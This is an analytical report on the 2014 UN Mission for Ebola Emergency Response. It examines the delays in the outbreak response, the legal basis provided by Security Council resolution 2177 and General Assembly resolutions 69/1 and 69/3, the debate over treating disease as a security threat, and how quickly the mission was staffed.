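# The 2014 UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response as a precedent for rapid UN crisis bodies

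## The Ebola outbreak and the UN's emergency arrangements before September 2014

The United Nations Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER) was a temporary body that coordinated the UN's work against the Ebola epidemic in West Africa from September 2014 to July 2015. It was the UN's first emergency health mission. The epidemic hit Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone hardest and was far larger than any previous Ebola outbreak. The UN's children's fund, UNICEF (2017), put the toll at 28,638 infections and 11,316 deaths between December 2013 and March 2016 in an evaluation of its own part in the response.

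People have kept studying the mission since the epidemic ended because the UN built it at short notice for a crisis that its existing bodies had failed to contain. After the mission closed, the United Nations (2016) published a lessons-learned report in which Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon's staff tried to work out which parts of the mission to repeat in future emergencies and which to avoid. In *The Mission to Stop Ebola*, a study for the International Peace Institute, Lupel and Snyder (2017) also looked for lessons for emergencies outside health.

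### How Ebola spreads and what stops it

Ebola spreads between people mostly through direct contact with blood and other bodily fluids, according to *Questions and answers about Ebola disease*, a guide from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC). A separate ECDC diagram of transmission shows that people who carry the virus aren't infectious until they have symptoms. If responders know who touched a patient, they can therefore monitor those people and isolate each one when the first symptoms appear, before they infect others.

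Contact tracing means finding people who were exposed to a patient and following them up. Isolation means moving the sick into a treatment centre, which the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends partly so that patients don't infect the relatives who would otherwise nurse them at home. Safe burial is necessary because the bodies of Ebola victims remain highly contagious. *Predicting the combined effects of case isolation, safe funeral practices* (2023) therefore models funerals as a separate route of infection, and assumes that a safely buried body infects nobody.

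How much each measure contributes is less certain. Epidemiologists summarise spread with the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. An epidemic grows while that number is above 1 and dies out once it falls below. *Modeling the effect of comprehensive interventions on Ebola virus transmission* estimates that burials account for 25.4% of the number in Guinea, 15.8% in Liberia and 6.5% in Sierra Leone. On those figures, strict burial practice alone could have controlled the epidemic in Guinea, because if funerals last two days, preventing more than about 70% of the infections at them would bring the number below 1. In Sierra Leone, preventing every infection at burials would still leave 93.5% of transmission, so the epidemic would keep growing if the number started above about 1.07.

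These shares are modelled, and the interview data on the subject are thin. *Exposure Patterns Driving Ebola Transmission in West Africa* used records of more than 19,000 patients, but only 33% of them reported any exposure to an earlier possible case, and the proportion who reported a funeral exposure fell as the epidemic went on. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. It is much safer to conclude that no country could rely on one measure alone. Running all of them takes beds, vehicles, laboratories, burial teams and people to go door to door, and the number required rises with the number of cases, so a late start meant that far more were needed.

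### December 2013 to September 2014

The first known patient was a small boy in Meliandou, a village of 31 households in the forests of south-eastern Guinea. WHO's *Origins of the 2014 Ebola epidemic* (2015) dates the start of his illness to 26 December 2013 and his death to two days later. The review *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016* (2017) also reports an investigation that dated his illness to 2 December and his death to four days later. Either way, the outbreak began in December, and nobody recognised it for nearly three months.

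On 24 January 2014 the head of the village health post reported five cases of severe diarrhoea that had quickly turned fatal. Two teams investigated within days, the second with staff from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. Both suspected cholera because the symptoms fitted and microscopy showed bacteria in the samples. On 1 February an infected relative of the boy took the virus to Conakry, the capital, and died there in a hospital whose staff had no reason to suspect Ebola and took no precautions against it.

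WHO's regional office for Africa opened an emergency file for suspected Lassa fever, a different viral disease, on 13 March, the same day that Guinea's health ministry issued its first alert. On 21 March the Institut Pasteur in Lyon narrowed the cause to the family of viruses that includes Ebola. On 22 March it identified the Zaire species, the most lethal of them, and Guinea's government notified WHO. WHO announced the outbreak on its website on 23 March, with 49 cases and 29 deaths. By then a few infected people had crossed into Liberia and Sierra Leone undetected, according to WHO's *Factors that contributed to undetected spread of the Ebola virus* (2015).

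Dixon and Schafer (2014) reported for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in *Ebola Viral Disease Outbreak*, that the three countries had 528 cases and 337 deaths by 18 June. This was already the largest Ebola outbreak ever documented, exceeding the previous record of 425 cases in Uganda in 2000–2001.

The international response began in earnest at the end of July. WHO (2014) announced on 31 July that its Director-General, Margaret Chan, would meet the region's presidents the next day to launch a joint $100 million response plan. On 8 August, Chan declared a public health emergency of international concern, WHO's highest formal alert under the International Health Regulations. She acted on the unanimous view of an expert committee, 138 days after WHO had announced the outbreak. The declaration came with temporary recommendations and, according to WHO's *Ebola Virus Disease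 in West Africa (2014-2015) IHR Emergency Committee*, stayed in force until 29 March 2016, eight months after UNMEER closed.

Ban took his first step on 12 August by appointing David Nabarro Senior UN System Coordinator for Ebola. Nabarro was to make sure that the various UN bodies worked together, and he kept his existing UN posts on food security and nutrition. In its notice of the appointment, the United Nations (2014) still described WHO as playing the central role and leading worldwide support for the affected countries.

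On 29 August the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone wrote a joint letter asking the UN to coordinate international support for their own efforts. On 5 September Ban publicly issued what he called an "international rescue call" for doctors, nurses, beds and trucks, according to ReliefWeb's *Ban issues ‘international rescue call’ to halt Ebola epidemic* (2014). Ten days later he passed the presidents' letter to the Security Council with the United Nations' *Letter dated 15 September 2014 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President* (2014).

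Three days later, on 8 September, Ban activated the UN's emergency response mechanism. He named Anthony Banbury, an American who had been Assistant Secretary-General for Field Support since 2009, as Nabarro's deputy and as crisis manager. According to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints Anthony Banbury of United States Deputy Ebola Coordinator*, Banbury's job was to coordinate the operational work of UN bodies, governments and charities "under a single platform". The UN had therefore assigned a version of UNMEER's later task before anyone had announced a mission.

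The case count had reached 5,335 by 14 September, a tenfold rise in 88 days, or one doubling about every 26 days. Ban proposed the mission to the General Assembly and the Security Council in the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 17 September 2014 from the Secretary-General* (2014), which gave the current doubling time as about three weeks, suggesting that the epidemic was speeding up. He also warned that the true total was probably much higher. The US disease-control agency was projecting 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by mid-January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. The whole epidemic ended at about a twentieth of the lower number, but Ban and the member states had to decide in September, with those projections in front of them.

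### The bodies that could have taken charge

WHO was the obvious candidate because it had the medical expertise and was already the lead agency. But as a UN specialized agency, it is governed by its own member states through the World Health Assembly, and its Director-General does not report to the Secretary-General, so Ban could consult Chan but had no authority to direct her. WHO's larger problem in 2014 was that it lacked the money and field capacity to run an operation of this size. Its estimate of its own needs rose from $71 million in early August to $600 million in early September, and donors did not meet it until later in the year.

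The UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) usually coordinates large humanitarian responses. It works through the cluster system, which groups aid agencies by sector, such as water, shelter or food, so that they divide the work and avoid duplicating supplies. The system existed for humanitarian catastrophes, but in the Ebola response it operated in Liberia and not across all three affected countries. Some critics argue that the UN bypassed OCHA when it should have used it.

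OCHA's role depends in turn on the Inter-Agency Standing Committee, which brings together the main humanitarian organisations inside and outside the UN. The committee's highest emergency classification in 2014 was level three, which triggered extra leadership, staff and coordination for the countries concerned. In August 2014 the committee kept WHO as the lead agency for Ebola, a decision that Lupel and Snyder call controversial, and it never declared the outbreak a level-three emergency.

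The UN also had its Operations and Crisis Centre, which had opened only in 2013. The centre could in theory have coordinated the different parts of the UN, and Banbury did work from there after 8 September. Lupel and Snyder judge that it had none of the operational, analytical or oversight capacity the job required.

### Why the committee did not declare a level-three emergency

According to the United Nations' lessons-learned report, the committee's members, the heads of the humanitarian organisations, disagreed about how to classify the crisis. They also doubted that humanitarian agencies were the right organisations to fight an outbreak, or had the capacity to, when they were already handling several level-three emergencies. The concern about capacity is understandable, because another level-three declaration would have drawn on experienced staff who were already busy elsewhere.

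UN agencies also disagreed about how to classify the crisis. Early on, WHO saw Ebola as primarily a health crisis. It wanted help with logistics and command but did not conclude that the whole UN system had to mobilise. Other agencies thought the crisis clearly extended beyond health, but they did not take the lead because it had started as a health crisis and they had no health expertise. The result was a stalemate, since WHO lacked logistical capacity and the agencies that had it deferred to WHO.

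By mid-September, reports of food shortages, closed schools and hospitals, rising unemployment, harsh quarantines and a breakdown of law and order had largely settled the argument in favour of the wider view. In his letter of 17 September, Ban wrote that Ebola was "no longer just a public health crisis". The phrase "no longer" is compatible with WHO having been right in the spring. The harder question is when the crisis changed character, and nobody was responsible for deciding this for the whole UN system.

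Marc Dubois and Caitlin Wake of the Overseas Development Institute, quoted by Lupel and Snyder, argued in 2015 that an early level-three declaration, with clusters in all three countries, could have given UN staff there more leadership support, including a humanitarian coordinator in each country and perhaps one for the region. UNICEF's experience offers some support for this argument. In early September it declared an internal level-three emergency, separate from the committee's classification, and its evaluators later attributed much of what UNICEF achieved to the procedures this made available. By mid-2015 it had delivered more than 8,000 tonnes of supplies, its largest supply operation up to then.

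The same evaluation also partly supports the sceptics. UNICEF opened its community care centres only from November, and many of the people consulted thought this was too late to cut transmission substantially. The evaluators also had trouble applying humanitarian standards and tools to a public health emergency. Aid workers who were used to earthquakes and suicide bombers were afraid to respond to Ebola, in part because for months nobody could guarantee to fly them out if they fell ill, and a higher classification would not have supplied the flights.

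Lupel and Snyder side with the sceptics. In their view, the available alternatives would have provided neither the health expertise nor the operational direction to stop the epidemic. They may well be right, but they are judging options the UN didn't try, and their institute had worked with Ban's own office on the official review of the mission. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that by early September WHO was leading without the means to do so, the humanitarian system had declined to treat Ebola as its emergency, and the crisis centre was too new to fill the gap.

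### UNMEER in brief

Ban proposed the mission in his letter of 17 September 2014, and the UN dates its establishment to 19 September, after votes in the Security Council and the General Assembly. The mission closed on 31 July 2015.

The mission had its headquarters in Accra, Ghana. Ban had specified a base in the region but outside the three worst-hit countries. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone each had a country office led by an Ebola Crisis Manager, and the mission added an office in Mali at the Malian government's request. The Mali office closed on 31 March 2015 and the Liberian one on 31 May. By then the Accra headquarters had also closed, except as a transit hub. The offices in Guinea and Sierra Leone stayed open until the mission ended.

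The head of mission was a Special Representative of the Secretary-General, who reported directly to Ban. Three people held the post:

- Anthony Banbury, whose appointment Xinhua's *UN chief appoints special envoy for Ebola, head of UNMEER* (2014) reported on 23 September 2014, led the mission through its start-up.
- Ismail Ould Cheikh Ahmed took over in January 2015 and left when Ban chose him as the UN's special envoy to Yemen.
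- Peter Graaff ran the mission from April 2015 until it closed; the United Nations' *UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER)*, an archived profile, lists him as acting head.

Ban made Nabarro his Special Envoy on Ebola on the same day that he appointed Banbury. Nabarro's post was separate from Banbury's and covered global strategy, fundraising and advocacy. He still held it when WHO took over oversight of the UN's remaining Ebola work on 1 August 2015.

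## Legal authority: what the Security Council and the General Assembly each decided

UNMEER came out of three documents from three consecutive days. On 17 September 2014, Ban wrote to the Security Council and the General Assembly that he had decided to establish a mission. On 18 September, the Security Council found in resolution 2177 that the outbreak was a threat to international peace and security. On 19 September, the General Assembly welcomed Ban's intention in resolution 69/1 and asked him to carry it out.

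The Council's finding was the most novel of these acts, but the Council didn't create UNMEER. The mission's authority came from Ban's powers as head of the UN's staff, from the consent of the three governments, and from the Assembly, which controls the UN's budget.

### Ban's letter of 17 September

In his letter (United Nations document A/69/389–S/2014/679), Ban wrote, "I have decided to establish a United Nations Mission," and later that he intended to establish it immediately. He asked the Security Council and the General Assembly for their support but did not ask either for permission. He sought approval only for money, and promised to send the Assembly a more detailed report on resources to approve.

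Ban set six principles for the mission:

1. Reinforce the leadership of the affected governments.
2. Have a rapid impact on the ground.
3. Coordinate closely with organisations outside the UN.
4. Fit the response to the needs of each country.
5. Reaffirm that WHO leads on all health issues.
6. Set benchmarks for the transition after the emergency, and make sure that the mission's work strengthens each country's systems.

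The first and fifth principles limited the mission's authority by requiring it to support governments rather than replace them and to leave medical leadership with WHO. Ban assigned it twelve tasks, ranging from contact tracing and safe burial to fuel, food and cash incentives for health workers, but none gave it power to compel anyone.

Ban also wrote that he had consulted Chan and the heads of the UN's agencies, and that they all agreed it was important to unite their Ebola work in West Africa under the mission's leadership. He needed their agreement because, although a Secretary-General can create a mission inside the UN Secretariat on his own, he can't put WHO under it that way.

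### What the Security Council decided on 18 September

Ban opened the Council's meeting by telling its members that he had decided to establish UNMEER, but the resolution they then adopted doesn't mention it. In the full text, printed in the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014), the Council expresses appreciation for the appointments of Nabarro and Banbury and welcomes a forthcoming high-level meeting on Ebola, so it was willing to endorse Ban's other steps by name.

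The omission was probably deliberate. Most of the 45 or so speakers after the vote welcomed the UN's coordinating role and approved of the mission. Argentina, then a member of the Council, argued that the General Assembly should take responsibility for responding to Ban's proposal, which the Assembly did the next day.

Only paragraph 11 of the resolution could be read as a mandate. In it, the Council asked Ban to help ensure that all relevant UN bodies sped up their response "in accordance with their respective mandates", which describes existing bodies working faster, not a new one. The Council uses quite different wording when it decides a mission's future. Three days earlier, in resolution 2176, it had endorsed Ban's recommendation to postpone planned cuts to the UN peacekeeping mission in Liberia (Burci and Quirin, 2014, *Ebola, WHO, and the United Nations*).

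The Council determined that the outbreak's "unprecedented extent" made it a threat to international peace and security. That wording suggests the finding was about the scale of this epidemic, not Ebola in general. The Council gave its reasons in the resolution's preceding paragraph: the outbreak was undermining the stability of the worst-hit countries, could reverse their recovery from conflict, and might lead to more civil unrest.

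Most of the rest of the resolution consists of requests for help. The Council called on states to provide field hospitals, laboratories, transport and trained staff. It also called for medical evacuation arrangements, whose absence had been keeping aid workers away.

The Security Council's most pointed requests concerned travel. Governments had closed borders, and airlines had stopped flying to the three countries, which made it harder to bring in doctors and supplies. The Council called on states to lift general Ebola-related travel and border restrictions that were isolating the affected countries. It called on airlines and shipping companies to keep their routes open, and urged states to follow the temporary recommendations WHO had issued with its emergency declaration in August.

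Samantha Power, the US ambassador, told the meeting that 130 countries had co-sponsored the resolution, more than any before it. The International Peace Institute's Global Observatory later reported 134. Sponsorship has no legal effect, and only the Council's fifteen members could vote, but the number of sponsors showed that support reached far beyond the Council.

### Whether the resolution bound anyone

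Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, member states must carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII. Once it determines under Article 39 that a threat to the peace exists, it can make recommendations, impose sanctions under Article 41 or authorise force under Article 42. Under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, the Council can mainly make recommendations.

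Lawyers disagree about whether resolution 2177 falls under Chapter VI or Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Opinio Juris' *The UN Security Council Takes up Ebola* (2014), a blog post from the day of the vote, put it under Chapter VI, apparently because of Russian concerns. The article *The Human Security Dimensions of Ebola* places the resolution's finding that the outbreak threatened international peace and security under Chapter VII. Murphy (2020), in *COVID-19 and the UN Security Council*, also treats the finding as an Article 39 determination and writes that the Council thereby activated its most powerful tool. Burci and Quirin write that the finding points to Chapter VII as the legal basis, but that it appears only in the preamble and the Council took no enforcement action.

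Burci and Quirin's reading fits the text best. The Council cited neither Chapter VI nor Chapter VII, and no specific article. Its finding closely follows the language of Article 39, which is hard to reconcile with Chapter VI. But Article 39 lets the Council stop at recommendations, so a finding under it doesn't by itself oblige states to do anything. Murphy's wording goes too far because the Council made the finding that would have let it use its strongest powers, but didn't use them.

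The verbs in the numbered paragraphs support this reading. The Council "encourages", "calls on", "urges", "commends" and "requests". It "decides" only once, in the last paragraph, to remain seized of the matter, which means keeping it on the agenda.

The verbs in Resolution 2177 don't quite settle whether it was binding. In a 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice held that a paragraph beginning "calls upon all States" was binding, after considering the whole resolution and its circumstances. But the Council had also declared South Africa's presence in Namibia illegal, and states had to act consistently with that declaration. Resolution 2177 contains nothing comparable. Opinio Juris describes its passages on travel as "direct instructions" to states and private industry, but Article 25 couldn't have bound airlines and shipping companies in any case, because they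 aren't members of the UN.

WHO's recommendations weren't binding either. The Security Council added political weight by urging states to follow them, but states could still ignore them, and some did. Two months later, Burci and Quirin called compliance uneven, especially with the recommendation against general border closures and flight suspensions.

### The General Assembly's two resolutions

On 18 September, before the Council had finished its work, the president of the UN General Assembly (2014) sent member states Ban's letter and a draft resolution that would welcome his intention to establish UNMEER. The Assembly adopted the resolution unanimously the following afternoon.

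Resolution 69/1, the UN General Assembly's *Measures to contain and combat the recent Ebola outbreak in West Africa* (2014), has three operative paragraphs. The Assembly first "welcomes the intention of the Secretary-General" to establish the mission, citing his letter in a footnote. It then asks him to take whatever measures are necessary to carry out that intention promptly and to report back in detail. Finally, it calls on member states and the whole UN system to support the mission fully.

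The Assembly called the outbreak a "public health crisis" with possible humanitarian, economic and social consequences. It didn't base its decisions on the Council's finding that Ebola threatened international peace. In the preamble to its own resolution, it noted resolution 2177 but didn't repeat that finding.

The Assembly endorsed Ban's plan and told him to proceed, but it did not write that it was establishing UNMEER itself. UN officials later described the events in much the same way. In *Statement to the General Assembly*, Ould Cheikh Ahmed (2015) reminded the Assembly that it had "welcomed the establishment of UNMEER". The most exact account is in the UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 1st meeting* (2014) of the Fifth Committee, its budget committee. On 3 October Susana Malcorra, Ban's chief of staff, told the committee that the mission had come into being after resolution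 69/1 and on the basis of Ban's letters. She did not cite resolution 2177 as a source of authority.

The Assembly's request still mattered legally because Article 98 of the Charter requires the Secretary-General to perform the functions that the UN's main bodies entrust to him. From 19 September, Ban was acting on the Assembly's instructions as well as his own decision, so a government that disliked the mission could no longer easily object that he had exceeded his powers.

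The second resolution, General Assembly resolution 69/3, *United Nations Mission for Ebola Emergency Response*, came out of the budget process. A UN record lists a draft with the same title, which the chair of the Fifth Committee submitted after informal consultations. Malcorra had asked for authority to commit $49.9 million through the end of 2014. Such authority lets the Secretary-General hire staff and sign contracts before the Assembly approves a full budget. Resolution 69/3 therefore gave UNMEER a financial basis rather than a new mandate.

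In the committee's discussion, several delegations limited what they were agreeing to. The African Group supported the request but said this did not mean it approved the structure Ban had proposed, which it thought might become top-heavy. The European Union agreed without prejudice to a later review. Both expected a detailed budget to follow. Member states had welcomed the mission in September without committing money to it, and the budget gave them a way to debate the mission's structure.

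### Why UNMEER needed no Council mandate

Article 97 of the Charter makes the Secretary-General the UN's chief administrative officer. He appoints its staff under rules that the Assembly sets, and he can assign them new tasks, name envoys and reorganise offices. Ban had already used this power to appoint Nabarro and Banbury to their first Ebola posts without a vote. UNMEER was a much larger use of the same power, and Ban said in his letter that he would make "maximum use" of his authority, including over personnel.

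Article 99 also allows the Secretary-General to bring threats to peace to the Council's attention. Burci and Quirin note that Kofi Annan, Ban's predecessor, said in 2005 that he was ready to use this power for an overwhelming outbreak of disease. Ban did not cite Article 99 in his letter, and a power to alert the Council has no bearing on whether he could create a mission.

The main check on the Secretary-General is the General Assembly's control of the budget. Under Article 17 of the UN Charter, the Assembly approves the budget and divides the cost among member states. Ban could appoint a head of mission and move existing staff to Accra, but he couldn't make member states pay for a large new organisation. He planned a trust fund for voluntary contributions, but a mission that depended entirely on donations could have collapsed if they ran short. In practice he needed the Assembly to approve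 funding, even though he had announced the mission before it voted.

The other limit is the sovereignty of the host countries. Article 2(7) of the Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except through enforcement measures under Chapter VII. A UN body would therefore need the Security Council's authorization to enter a country against its government's will. UNMEER did not need it because the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had asked for the UN's help in August. Ban applied the same rule to any expansion, limiting deployment to other countries whose governments requested it.

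UN peacekeepers normally have the host government's consent and still serve under a Council mandate, so consent alone doesn't explain why UNMEER had none. UNMEER also did different work. It had no troops, no authority to use force, and no power to close a road or quarantine a village. Burci and Quirin conclude that it was a new kind of mission, an emergency health mission that Ban deployed under his own authority, rather than a peacekeeping operation or a political mission.

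The UN would have needed a binding Security Council decision to enforce quarantine, force governments to reopen their borders, or send medical teams into a country that had refused them. Ban proposed none of these measures in 2014, although a panel advising Annan on new threats had envisaged in 2004 that the Council might work with WHO to enforce quarantine under Chapter VII.

### What the Council's finding added

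On the day of the Council's vote, Phelan, Gostin and Lucey (2014) argued in their statement *A United Nations Security Council Resolution is Essential to Preventing the Threat* that only the Security Council had the legal power to lead an international response, because states had to obey its decisions. WHO's recommendations were only advice, they said, and the International Health Regulations contained no means of mobilising health workers, equipment or peacekeepers across borders. They wanted the Council to take charge and call on states to send medical staff, and peacekeepers to protect health workers and support contact tracing and isolation.

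Those who considered a Security Council resolution essential were right that the International Health Regulations were weak. But the Council's resolution on Ebola of 18 September 2014 did not put it in charge of any part of the response, and UNMEER went ahead anyway. If a resolution was essential, it can't have been because the Regulations were weak.

Phelan and colleagues also argued that a resolution would raise the epidemic's profile and lend legitimacy to the response. This political argument holds up better. Many governments used the Council's meeting to announce new pledges publicly, and diplomats could cite the unanimous resolution when pressing a neighbouring country to reopen its border. Despite their doubts about enforcement, Burci and Quirin judge that the Council gave considerable political support to WHO's recommendations.

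The Council's backing also helped UNMEER within the UN. The peacekeeping missions in the region worked under Council mandates, and UNMEER could ask them for help but could not change those mandates. In October the Council's members asked Ban to help ensure that the missions responded urgently to UNMEER's requests, within their existing mandates and capacities. Ban already managed the missions through the Secretariat, but their commanders now also knew that the Council wanted them to help.

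Two of the largest contributors announced help before the Council voted. The United States said it would deploy 3,000 troops, and Britain announced a package of treatment beds. The resolution was therefore not responsible for everything that followed, and the rise in donor money after the votes has several possible causes.

HIV/AIDS is also a weaker precedent than Phelan and colleagues suggest. They write that two earlier Council resolutions on the disease, from 2000 and 2011, transformed the response to it and ultimately created the Global Fund, which finances treatment and prevention. But the Global Fund dates from 2002, so the 2011 resolution can't have helped create it. And according to Burci and Quirin, the Council had avoided classifying HIV/AIDS as a threat to international peace. The Ebola finding was the first of its kind, so there was no earlier case from which to predict its effects.

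UNMEER did not legally need the Security Council's finding. Ban could have created the same mission with the same powers if the Council had never met. The finding probably helped the mission politically, because without it he might have had more trouble getting governments to cooperate.

### The objection to treating a disease as a security matter

Critics of resolution 2177 object, for several reasons, that it "securitised" a public health problem. Securitisation, a term from the Copenhagen School of international-relations theorists, means presenting an issue as a security threat, which can make exceptional measures seem justified.

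The People's Health Movement (2018), a network of health activists, argues that governments reacted in September 2014 because they feared Ebola would reach Western societies, not out of concern for West Africans. If that is right, the precedent is bad for poor countries, because a disease that kills many people but is unlikely to spread abroad would get no such response. Money might also move from ordinary clinics to surveillance of infections that could reach rich countries.

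The text of the resolution is some evidence against this account, because a Council that cared only about keeping Ebola out of rich countries would have had little reason to demand that borders stay open. Power also told the meeting that the first reaction, to seal off the affected countries, had been counterproductive. But governments can also oppose travel bans out of self-interest, if they believe that ending the epidemic at its source is the best way to protect themselves, and many speeches that day appealed to this kind of self-interest.

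A second worry, and a practical one in West Africa, is that calling a disease a security threat encourages a military response. Phelan and colleagues describe mass quarantines, deployments of security forces and clashes with civilians in countries where people had good reason to distrust uniformed forces, and they acknowledge that this distrust undermined medical work. It is therefore odd that they wanted peacekeepers to support contact tracing and isolation.

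In *Infectious diseases as a new threat to international peace and security* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2016), the international lawyer Ilja Pavone answers the charge of militarisation by pointing out that the Council made recommendations and didn't send troops to police borders, prevent unrest or guard burials. Pavone concludes that the resolution was less revolutionary than many scholars had thought. This is a good defence of the resolution itself. The US government decided to send American troops to Liberia, so the Council wasn't responsible for their deployment, although its language may have made military help seem more normal.

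Colombia raised a narrower legal objection. According to Wilson's *Collective Security, ‘Threats to the Peace’, and the Ebola Outbreak*, Colombia accepted that Ebola could erode stability in some of the affected countries but denied that it was a threat to international peace and security in general. Colombia was not on the Council at the time, so the vote was still unanimous.

Wilson thinks the finding was within the Council's powers. Article 39 doesn't require an armed attack, or even a dispute between states, and it leaves the Council so much discretion that only an extreme case would exceed it. Since the Cold War the Council has treated human rights abuses, the overthrow of elected governments and the humanitarian effects of civil wars as threats to peace. Wilson sees the Ebola finding as part of this practice and identifies grounds that states gave for it, including economic damage,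 food shortages, the risk of spread and the danger to countries that had recently emerged from conflict.

That answers Colombia's legal point, but it is a weaker response to critics of securitisation, who can reply that the Council's wide discretion is part of their concern.

Burci and Quirin defend the two bodies' actions more directly, calling them proportionate to an outbreak that had grown from a public health problem into a threat to whole states. They describe a division of labour in which the Council dealt with the security consequences, UNMEER coordinated and WHO kept the lead on health. Burci was WHO's legal counsel and Quirin worked in his office, so they had an interest in an account that left WHO's role intact. They also wrote in November 2014, when they themselves thought it too early to judge the resolutions' impact. Their strongest point is that sanctions and military force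 have to be directed at someone, such as a government or an armed group, and so can't be used against a virus.

The Council's response to COVID-19 fits this view. According to Villarreal (2021), its July 2020 resolution stressed that the pandemic could endanger international peace and demanded a general ceasefire, but the Council again took no extraordinary measures under Chapter VII.

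## Speed: how quickly the mission was authorised, staffed and working

The legal acts that launched UNMEER took three days. On 3 October 2014 Malcorra, Ban's chief of staff, told the General Assembly's budget committee that the mission had been an "incredibly fast-track proposal". According to the United Nations' *Budget Committee Adopts Work Programme of Current Session*, she counted from Sunday 14 September, three days before the date on Ban's letter, to Friday 19 September, when the Assembly voted to approve this new kind of mission, a total of five days.

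The delays came before the proposal and after the vote. WHO took months to declare an emergency, Ban took another five weeks to propose a mission, and the mission then needed at least six weeks to reach full strength.

### Five intervals

| Interval | From | To | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First alarm to WHO declaration | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 days |
| Declaration to mission | 8 August | 19 September | 42 days |
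| Presidents' appeal to resolution 69/1 | 29 August | 19 September | 21 days |
| Authority to first staff in the region | 19 September | 29 September | 10 days |
| Authority to full operating capacity | 19 September | Early November 2014 or January 2015 | 6 to 8 weeks, or about 15 weeks or more |

The best date for the "first alarm" is 23 March, when WHO announced the outbreak publicly, because any government could have acted on the news from then on. Counting from the health ministry's alert on 13 March would make the interval 148 days, and counting from the village health post's report on 24 January would make it 196. But nobody knew until late March that the disease was Ebola, so the longest count mostly measures how hard the outbreak was to detect.

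Of the 42 days between WHO's declaration and the Assembly's vote, 37 had passed before anyone proposed a mission, going by the date Malcorra gave for the proposal. The Assembly voted five days later. Before the proposal, Ban had taken smaller steps, the first appointments of Nabarro and Banbury. The three presidents asked for help 21 days before the vote, within the same 42-day period, and 16 of those 21 days had passed by the time of the proposal.

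Banbury reached Accra on 29 September, ten days after the vote, and Malcorra later treated that day as the start of the deployment. By 3 October the mission had more than 50 staff in the region. But it began by borrowing people from the UN peacekeeping mission in Liberia and from UN offices in the affected countries, so some of the 50 were probably already nearby.

### When the mission reached full capacity

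By 14 October, 25 days after the vote, UNMEER had deployed 84 international staff, according to Lupel and Snyder. The United Nations' *Letter dated 12 January 2015 from the Secretary-General* (2015) reports 211 staff and other personnel by 31 December, including 126 in the affected countries. The 211 included 21 field crisis managers, whose job was to coordinate the response in individual districts.

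Deployment appears to have slowed after 14 October. The mission added more than three people a day up to that date and fewer than two a day from then until the end of the year, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same categories of people. The slowdown is consistent with the mission borrowing the available people first and then having to search for the rest.

Lupel and Snyder give two different impressions of when the mission was fully working. When discussing the scale-up, they write that it took "approximately six to eight weeks to reach full operating capacity", a figure from *Saving Lives*, Adam Kamradt-Scott's 2015 study of the civil-military response. Counting from the vote, that means between 31 October and 14 November. But when describing the mission's stages, they write that the second began in January 2015 "after UNMEER attained full operating capacity". January began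 almost 15 weeks after the vote.

The two statements could both be true, since the mission could have reached full capacity in November and started a new stage in January, especially since its head also changed that month. But the phrasing suggests that one event led to the other, and Lupel and Snyder don't define full capacity in either place.

The evidence on equipment fits the earlier date fairly well. The mission met its thirty-day targets by sending advance teams to Ghana and opening its three country offices. According to UNMEER's *External Situation Report* (2014), 140 vehicles from the UN peacekeeping mission in Darfur had arrived by air in Accra and the three countries by 11 November, in the eighth week, and staff in Accra expected to send the remaining vehicles to Conakry and Freetown that week.

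The evidence on staff fits January better. If staff arrived at a steady rate between the two counts, the mission had only about 135 of its eventual 211 at the end of the eighth week. The United Nations concluded in its lessons-learned exercise that UNMEER had deployed quickly but "took time to become operational and fully staffed". The offices and much of the transport were therefore probably in place by mid-November, but the full staff was not there until around the turn of the year. Any estimate that the UN can build such a mission in six to eight weeks needs that qualification.

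The UN's day count makes the start-up look shorter than it was. In his January letter, Ban described 1 January as 90 days after the mission was established, although it was 104 days after the vote. His count must therefore start in early October, when the mission was already on the ground.

### What six to eight weeks could cost

If cases keep doubling every three weeks, the pace Ban gave in his letter, they multiply by 2^(*t*/3) in *t* weeks. That is a factor of four in six weeks and about 6.3 in eight.

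Ban's letter gave a starting figure of nearly 5,000 reported cases. On his assumption that cases would double every three weeks, there would have been nearly 20,000 after six weeks and over 30,000 after eight. The number of beds, burial teams and contact tracers would have had to grow about sixfold in those eight weeks to meet the same inadequate share of the need as in September. A mission of fixed size that arrived two months late could therefore meet only about a sixth of the share it could have met on the first day.

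The result is sensitive to the doubling time. In January 2015 the United Nations said the outbreak had been doubling every three to four weeks the previous September. With a four-week doubling time, the multipliers fall to 2.8 after six weeks and 4 after eight.

By 31 December, 15 weeks after Ban's letter, the official count was 20,206 cases. It would have been nearly 160,000 if cases had kept doubling every three weeks. The number of new cases each week had been roughly level since the beginning of October, before either of the dates Lupel and Snyder give for the mission being fully working. The doubling calculation therefore overstates the harm done by the start-up delay. It is still the right way to judge the decision to hurry, because nobody in September could have known that the growth was about to stop.

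### What made the start quick

Access to assessed contributions, which UN member states are obliged to pay, did the most to help UNMEER start quickly. Most humanitarian work depends on voluntary contributions, so an agency that wants to expand in a crisis usually has to persuade donors first.

Ban committed $2 million at once under an existing rule for unforeseen expenses. The United Nations issued the mission's first budget report on 24 September, five days after the vote on the mission. The Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, which examines budget requests for the Assembly, finished its review on 30 September. The United Nations reported that the Fifth Committee then approved the request by consensus and that the Assembly adopted the funding resolution on 9 October, 20 days after the vote on the mission.

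The governments funded the mission on the basis of little more than an initial concept. The advisory committee told the UN General Assembly that Ban's staff had been unable to make a thorough analysis or give full details because the matter was urgent and they were still planning. The committee still recommended the money, but reserved its opinion on everything else. In its lessons-learned exercise, the United Nations singled out the decision to fund an initial concept and adjust it later as instrumental in the rapid response.

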